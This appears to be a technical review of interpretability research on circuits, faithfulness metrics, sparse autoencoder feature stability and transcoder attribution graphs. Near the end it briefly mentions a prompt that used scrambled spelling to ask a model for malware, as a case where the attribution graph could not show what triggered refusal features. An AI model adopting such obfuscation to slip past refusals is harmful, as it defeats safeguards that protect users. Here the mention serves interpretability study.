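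Having more than one interpretation is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose output stays within a chosen error of the circuit's output. Under this definition an interpretation can't be unique, because the analyst chooses how much detail its variables capture. A coarse and a detailed account of the same computation can both be right, and two different circuits can have the same interpretation. The XOR results are more troubling because every explanation there used the same level of detail, and many still contradicted each other.

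Like unstable edges, such contradictions matter little if the goal is only to predict or steer a model's behaviour, but claiming that the model uses one algorithm rather than another requires evidence that rules out the other.

### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that GPT-2's circuit for the indirect-object task is not unique. They found one circuit by training a mask that switches edges on or off, then trained another mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. They set all edges outside a circuit to zero, so the circuit had to do the task without help from the rest of the model. Both circuits chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

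Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap on the name task is roughly twice what chance would produce. The overlap would probably be larger if measured by shared components instead of shared edges. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP layers, so circuits with over a thousand edges can connect many of the same heads through different edges.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms, each able to support the task independently, but one of their own tests makes this doubtful. Deleting the smaller circuit from the full model removes only 96 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. An independent mechanism should have kept working, so either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the other circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched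 off.

The evidence against a shared core is also weaker than it looks. Across 20 runs with the overlap penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in any circuit (0.15%) appeared in every one. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and Chen and colleagues found that the 11 edges alone reach over 90% accuracy. Three of the 11, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output, reach 86.7% on their own.

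Removing these three edges from the circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%. When they banned all three edges while searching, they found no circuit for the task with accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names and looked for a separate circuit for each order. But this changes the task, because if the names always come in the same order, the answer is always the first name mentioned, or always the second, and a circuit can get it right without detecting any repetition.

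Another problem with testing circuits in isolation is that they may do the task by a method the full model doesn't normally use. The three-edge circuit is a possible example. Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as working against the right answer, because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head has no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all tokens equally and lowers the score of each. The repeated name would have its score lowered twice, leaving the right name with the higher score.

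The search objective affects how similar the circuits are. With Edge Pruning, another mask-training method, the least similar pair of circuits for the name task had an overlap of 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, but 0.064 when they only had to get the name right. Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many solutions. If each edge adds a small amount to the output, a large network has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same total. Any subset whose total gives the right answer passes. Under its assumptions, this argument proves that such circuits exist, but not that the model relies on each of them.

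*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied exhaustive testing to language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time. The models answered two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of which country the tower is in, which often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

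The full set of neurons was rarely necessary to change the answer. Among the questions where the full set did change it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. Some of these pairs may therefore reflect answers that were easy to change rather than duplicate mechanisms. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, although random neurons never changed it.

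### The test helps to define the circuit

A circuit's score depends partly on the test, which matters when comparing two circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-evaluated the published name circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They varied whether the ablation removed whole components or single edges, what replaced the missing activations, and whether the ablation distinguished between token positions. Depending on these choices, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the circuit's original description, with specified edges at specified positions, had a median score well above 100%.

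A circuit's score depends even on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original paper divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

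Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the preceding characters are "x". One edge carries only information about token position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and a circuit found this way excludes the edge. Setting the value to zero, called zero ablation, destroys the position information, so a circuit found that way includes it. An earlier evaluation searched with replacement values but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, so its three search algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

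The choice of replacement values matters in trained models too. In Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found 12 neurons that looked important for questions about capital cities, because setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations barely changed from one question to the next, so the neurons probably supply something the model needs for all such questions, rather than information about a particular city.

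Two circuits can differ because the researchers asked different questions. A circuit found by zero ablation includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while one found with counterfactual names may include only what selects the correct name.

### Different circuits with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and method fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. Each random sequence contained five tokens, a target token, ten distractors and then the same five tokens again, and the model had to predict the target by copying it from earlier in the sequence. The rule is the same whether the tokens are common or rare.

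They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, four frequency bands, and a control condition with a natural mix of frequencies. Three independent datasets for each combination of model and frequency condition gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time as long as the output distribution stays close to the full model's. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

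The circuits looked specialised because those for rare tokens were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. But the difference in Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, and even circuits from the same band had an index of 0.39 in the largest model. Most of the variation came from rerunning the search on new data.

To test for real specialisation, Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. They then measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

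transfer efficiency = average improvement on the other conditions / improvement on the edges' own band

A value of 1 means the edges help equally on every band, while specialised edges should score much lower. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where the additional edges improved accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. Random edges added at most about 3 points. Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function.

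The edges that the circuits share explain most of their performance, but only if "shared" is defined fairly loosely. Edges present in all five conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. In the models above 70 million parameters, edges present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions probably excludes edges that can substitute for one another.

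Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands. Models with more than 70 million parameters then gave the answer from the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. This is weaker evidence than the transfer results because the swap worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the stream probably already contains the answer. It shows that the bands store the answer in a compatible form, but it is little evidence of how the model found it.

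A test that never finds specialisation would produce the same results, so the study included a positive control. The researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers on MLP layers. The test detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06. The test can therefore find two cleanly separated mechanisms, though partly shared mechanisms in a language model could be harder to detect.

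The test could also miss small effects. Depending on the model, an own-band advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The measured advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. Setting ablated edges to zero removed these advantages, but it also made the three largest models perform so badly that there was little left to measure. With average activations as replacements, the advantage was not significant, but transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 0.66. The results rule out large differences between frequency bands more convincingly than small ones. The test also can't detect specialisation by token position or by features within a component.

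The study also shows that an incomplete circuit can look almost perfect, depending on how researchers score it. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit. The more common source-level test keeps every outgoing connection from any component that contributes at least one edge, including connections that the search rejected. For the edges shared by all five conditions, source-level scores were 22 to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level scores. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% on the edge-level test and about 97% on the source-level test.

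A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99, and edges shared by at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410m showed a significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points.

### One task analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model would write compatible explanations of it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and circuits could be a source of that documentation.

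Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and registered his analysis plan before the main run. The plan crossed seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation method, the source of counterfactual prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. All the options came from published implementations. Every run with one of the discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

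Fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement about which part of the network it mainly occupied and how widely it was spread, such as "early layers, distributed". If n_c combinations out of N give claim c, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The result was 73.2%. The most common claim, at 41.1% of combinations, was that the behaviour is located in a distributed set of early-layer components. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it is located in a sparse set of late-layer components. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

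Mahale proposes a filing criterion that requires at least a share 1 − α of analyses to give the most common claim, where α is the tolerance. Even a generous tolerance of 20% requires 80% agreement, and he found only 41.1%. Requiring every analysis to use the same evaluation metric, the most influential single choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001, and such pairs make up about 18% of all comparisons. Only about a fifth of pairs have circuits of equal size. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of the same size using only their location in the network, and 27% of pairs still disagreed.

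That 27% is an average over two very different groups. All circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges produced the same claim, probably because they touch so much of the network. For circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, Mahale's figures imply that about 45% of same-size pairs produced different claims when the claim also described how spread out the circuit was.

Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component and always leads to the same claim. When Mahale pooled all sizes, disagreement was lower for random circuits (67.7%) than for discovered ones (73.2%). But with size held fixed, discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random ones. This advantage came from circuits of 200 edges or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits were still more consistent.

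Large random circuits would pass the filing criterion with perfect agreement, so it has the same weakness as a stability score. It also weights every combination equally, even those whose circuits perform poorly. Over half of the surviving combinations used comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much removing the circuit harms performance. A circuit with only a few edges can pass that test without being able to do the task alone.

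### Why the two studies seem to disagree

If all these circuits were versions of one mechanism, Mahale argues, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. He measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on a prompt 60.3% of the time, but given their accuracies, they would agree nearly that often by chance (kappa was only 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, contrary to the explanation Makou and colleagues give for their results.

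The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a token | Indirect object identification |
| Discovery | ACDC with one threshold per model | Gradient-based methods with many settings |
| What varied | Token frequency and dataset | Analysis settings, prompt wording and seed |
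| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70M | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Jaccard index | Averages of 0.37 to 0.79 | Median of 0.04 |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other conditions | Agreement on individual prompts |

Circuit quality is probably the most important difference. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, and average accuracy at the worst-performing size was 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Circuits that can't do the task offer little evidence about whether working circuits share a mechanism. The discovery method may contribute. When Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models.

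The low agreement can't be due only to inaccurate circuits, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%. Chen and colleagues' circuits for the same model and task also shared few edges, despite having perfect accuracy. But kappa is hard to interpret for very accurate circuits. Two circuits that are each right on 95 of 100 prompts make only five errors each, and those errors may be borderline cases that depend on which edges are missing or what replaced them. Even a single mechanism could therefore produce unrelated errors under two different sets of ablations.

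The same correction for chance agreement weakens some evidence on the other side. Makou and colleagues report that, in models with more than 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on individual examples 78% to 93% of the time. The circuits' average accuracy in these models ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits with 88% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree 79% of the time, and two with 96% accuracy would agree 92% of the time. The reported agreement is about what unrelated errors would produce, so kappa might be close to zero in this study too.

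The studies may not contradict each other. Makou and colleagues show that circuits with different edges can work equally well on each other's inputs, and Mahale shows that circuits from different analyses tend to fail on different prompts. Both findings could be true if each circuit is missing different parts of one shared mechanism, or if the circuits are separate mechanisms that happen to be similarly accurate. The transfer results favour a shared mechanism for copying, a simple task with a well-known solution, but they don't establish one for the name task.

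### Looking for a shared core

A different method gives some further support for a shared core. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2B represents toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect each concept from the residual stream. They then replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that imitate those layers using a small number of active features, and traced which features contributed to each probe's score.

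The resulting graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues interpret the graphs as many circuits that share one core. For a single prompt, graphs at neighbouring layers also overlapped by about 0.9 from the middle of the network onwards.

The comparison with random features is lenient. A feature that is rarely active can't predict much across 100 prompts, so any good predictor must be active often. Comparing good predictors with other equally active features would be a fairer test. A recurring feature may also reflect the dataset rather than the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detects the kind of text. A later graph can also include most of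 the features from an earlier one, which would make the overlap between layers high in any case.

The edge-based results are stronger because they test whether the core can do the task, but they vary with how the core is defined. Chen and colleagues required an edge to appear in all 20 runs and found 11 such edges, which were enough for over 90% accuracy in choosing between two names. Makou and colleagues found that the edges shared by all five conditions were often not enough to predict an exact token, while those shared by at least three of the five were sufficient. Nobody has yet applied this majority rule to Mahale's grid.

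A decisive experiment would compare circuits from all these methods on the same model and task. Researchers could use GPT-2 small and the name task, keep only circuits that recover at least 90% of the model's accuracy at the edge level, and compare circuits of similar size under the same ablation. They could then compare logit differences on each prompt, which contain much more information than right or wrong answers. Rerunning each circuit with new counterfactual prompts would show how much agreement to expect even between identical circuits.

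The most important test would change an intermediate step. In the published account of the name task, S-Inhibition Heads carry a signal about which name is repeated. Researchers could replace this signal in every circuit with its value from a prompt where the other name is repeated. Circuits that use the published mechanism should switch their answers, and by similar amounts. If a circuit's answer didn't change, it would be using a different mechanism. The three-edge circuit is an obvious candidate because it bypasses those heads. Running the test on a model with two known mechanisms, like the one in the positive control, would show whether it can detect such a difference.

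Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, one of the models in the copying study, but it keeps the name task and nearly the same grid. It will show whether his disagreement rates hold in another model. To learn which circuits describe the mechanism the model uses, researchers would also have to swap the signal in the full model, with nothing ablated, and see which circuits predict the change in its output.

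## How stable the features found by sparse autoencoders are

A transformer's architecture fixes its heads, layers and edges, so two analysts of GPT-2 at least start from the same list of parts. But researchers usually get features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations, and another training run can produce a different list of features. A circuit made of features can therefore vary because of the SAE's training, before anyone measures indirect effects.

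### How an SAE produces features

An SAE takes one activation vector h, such as the residual stream at one layer and token, and rebuilds it in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes a score for every feature, and the function σ sets most scores to zero. The result, z, records how strongly each feature is active. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec, with length 1) by its activity and adds the results. An SAE for GPT-2 small, where the vector has 768 dimensions, might have 16,384 features, with only 64 active on any one token.

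Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second penalises activity. In a ReLU SAE, σ sets negative scores to zero and R is the sum of the activities. Penalising this sum pushes weak activities towards zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

The random seed affects the result through the starting weights. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) starts each feature in a uniformly random direction. The loss has many local minima, so runs with different starting weights can end in different ones.

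Some of those minima can be equally good. Suppose that the activations lie in a plane and point in every direction equally often. Three feature directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild any of them exactly, with at most two features active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second set with exactly the same loss, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so perpendicular ones score 0.)

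### Matching the features of two runs

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so researchers comparing two training runs first have to match the features of one to those of the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines within 0.04 of zero, so 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between matched directions.

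Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

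Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well which texts would activate it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that are easy to interpret.

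Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and larger values of k, and more with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even with similar numbers of active features. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK SAEs more consistent. Brzozowski and Chung add that different numbers of dead features, which almost never activate, may explain part of the disagreement.

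Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match for each feature of one SAE. They counted any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. This rule is simpler than Paulo and Belrose's, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In the table below, explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

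| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU is more stable here but reconstructs the activations less well. That trade-off doesn't fully explain the difference, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 have almost the same explained variance, yet 76% of the ReLU SAE's features are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, also has fewer unstable features than TopK at the same explained variance. More training doesn't eliminate unstable features either. In the main TopK setting, their share levelled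 off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by switching off random stable features and, separately, random unstable ones. They measured how much worse the SAE rebuilt the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the damaged reconstruction replaced its residual stream. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. By those averages, the removed unstable features were active about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones, yet removing them harmed reconstruction and prediction much less.

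Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Among features with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. An unstable feature typically responds to something like words that start with "Tro", while a stable one might respond to phrases like "no longer".

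These results concern average importance, though. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand barely affects the average loss, even if it determines the output on that token, so someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour can't assume that the relevant feature is in the stable group.

Training dozens of SAEs to find out which features are stable takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run on Pythia-70m. Their classifier used six simple statistics, such as how often a feature is active. Given one feature that recurred in both of the other seeds and one that recurred in neither, it ranked the recurring one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The test left out features that recurred in only one of the two seeds,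 which are presumably harder to classify. The same study found that stability can depend heavily on k. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256, where most features were hardly ever active.

The best single predictor of a feature's stability was how close its direction is to its nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where the directions go. A crowded feature might match some nearby direction by luck, so the researchers also compared activity. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations near zero. Most of the stable features in this test therefore match in activity as well as direction.

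### Recovering a subspace without its features

An unstable feature may be absent from another run, or the other run may have divided the same region of activation space differently, as in the example with three directions in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the second possibility by comparing the subspaces that the unstable features span. Let X hold the unstable directions from one run, and let P project onto the r main directions of the unstable features in another run. The share of X that the other run's subspace captures is

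‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

Subspaces from other runs did nearly as well on this measure as the subspace from the same run. Individually, the features almost never reappeared.

A synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. The researchers created 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and the researchers trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several random seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly every time. The features they learned for the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. However, the subspaces spanned by these learned features were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

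Twenty directions in a plane can't be told apart the way 20 generic directions can. Many pairs of vectors in the plane have the same sum, and an SAE's loss doesn't favor the true pair over the others that give the correct sum.

Rotation within the plane is probably only part of the explanation. The learned features presumably also mix in directions from outside the plane. If each SAE had only learned 20 other directions in the plane, nearly every one would have had a neighbour within 46 degrees in the next run and counted as a match.

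The data still contained the individual features. The researchers took activations where only one unstable feature was active, subtracted the rest of the reconstruction, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the 20 true directions. The method requires knowing how many true features there are, which nobody knows for language models, so it isn't a practical fix for them.

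In GPT-2, the shared subspaces are also large. The unstable directions have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions over which they spread) of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable ones. Any fixed subspace of 450 dimensions captures about 59% of a random direction on average, so overlap between runs is much less impressive for a subspace with hundreds of dimensions than for one with only a few. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the subspace account as one mechanism behind unstable features, and it may not explain all of them.

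### Runs that start from the same place

Agreement between runs is evidence about the data only if the runs could have disagreed. Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 as a more stable design, but the original comparison with ordinary SAEs did not account for this condition. Each feature direction in an archetypal SAE is a weighted average of cluster centres in the activations, plus a small correction. Brzozowski and Chung found that every archetypal run started from the same centres, so the decoders were identical before training began. The ordinary SAEs started from different random directions.

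They trained both designs from random starts on Pythia-160M and tracked the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. It fell to 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs after 50 million tokens, but only from 0.88 to 0.35 for archetypal SAEs. When they instead started ordinary SAEs from the shared cluster centres, the runs were more alike than archetypal ones, with a distance of 0.112 compared with 0.170 under one-to-one matching, and reconstructed the activations better. The shared start explains the original stability advantage of archetypal SAEs, at least for the one language model layer and one set of images tested, with default settings.

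Cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement. If all activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, vectors near them will have high cosine similarity even if they differ in other ways. Brzozowski and Chung found that cluster centres from Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with each other. After they subtracted the mean activation, the average was 0.002.

A shared start may also affect the main study of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations. They compared the smaller runs with the largest one, using the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality with 25 million activations, but the features were still changing. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, where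 "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, whatever the cosine:

| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens.)

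An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. However, the runs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were independent. One of these pairs has a similarity below 0.2. Both of its descriptions mention mathematical expressions, but one centres on the word "average" and the other on formatting and code, so the features may have been matched mainly because they started in the same direction. If so, the "same partner" figures are weak evidence of agreement, and SAEs with independent seeds might share fewer features than the table suggests.

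Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, the features learned from a reduced dataset approach those learned from the full one as the data grows. Both runs must have the same objective, their average losses must converge to the same function, training must get close to the best solution, and every best solution must contain the same features, in any order. More data helps with the second condition. The fourth assumes that the features are identifiable, and the example with three directions in a plane violates it regardless of the amount of data.

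### Whether matched features have the same effect

Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour, because two features can point the same way and be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a model's activations, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if

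‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖² ≤ 0.25

with both sums taken over 500 images. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and tested 2,560 matched pairs. A strong match below has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

| Setting | Active features per token | All pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
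|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 304 of 512 | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 | 368 of 640 |

No weak match passed in any setting, and neither did any of the 1,536 pairs with shuffled partners. In practice, a pair needed a cosine above 0.7 to pass, but 41% of the strong matches in DINOv2's layer 6 still failed.

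The geometry explains why the usual threshold is too generous here. Applied at the layer where the features are removed, the same error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the features' activity agrees across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with identical activity and a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, more than twice the limit. With equal strengths, cρ has to be at least 0.875. A rule based on this error, which needs no computation in later layers, mispredicted only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

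Li also tried replacing a feature with a combination of features from the other SAE, which might work if the two runs had divided the same region differently. Using a fitted weighted sum of all the other SAE's features raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, for example from 304 to 345 in DINOv2's layer 6. In any setting, it made at most 11 of the weak matches pass. Two SAEs' features can span the same directions even when weighted sums of one SAE's activations don't reproduce the other's, so researchers can't rely on a shared subspace to translate a claim about one feature into the other SAE's features.

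### What a replacement network leaves out

Even a perfectly repeatable set of features wouldn't capture everything in the activations. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, matters more when features become the parts of a circuit. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built such circuits with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

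When the transcoder replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so agreement could be higher on ordinary text. But Barez and colleagues caution that the test used short texts like those the transcoder was trained on, and that agreement could be lower on unusual inputs.

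To explain the model's behaviour on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues corrected the network. They ran the original model, recorded the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and added these differences back as constants. They also froze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the model's normalisation layers. The corrected network matches the original exactly on that prompt only because of these corrections.

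The corrections appear as error nodes in the attribution graph, a diagram of how the features, tokens and errors influence the output. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs, so its influence can't be traced back to the prompt. In one example graph, 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or tokens, but only 61% of the influence on the output came through paths that started at the prompt rather than at an error node. The losses compound along a path. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps, the average path length in another graph.

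On one prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph included features related to refusal, but because of these errors it didn't show what had triggered them.

Freezing attention also means that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The graph also normally leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For instance, the model's "can't answer" features have to be suppressed before it answers a question about someone it has learned about.

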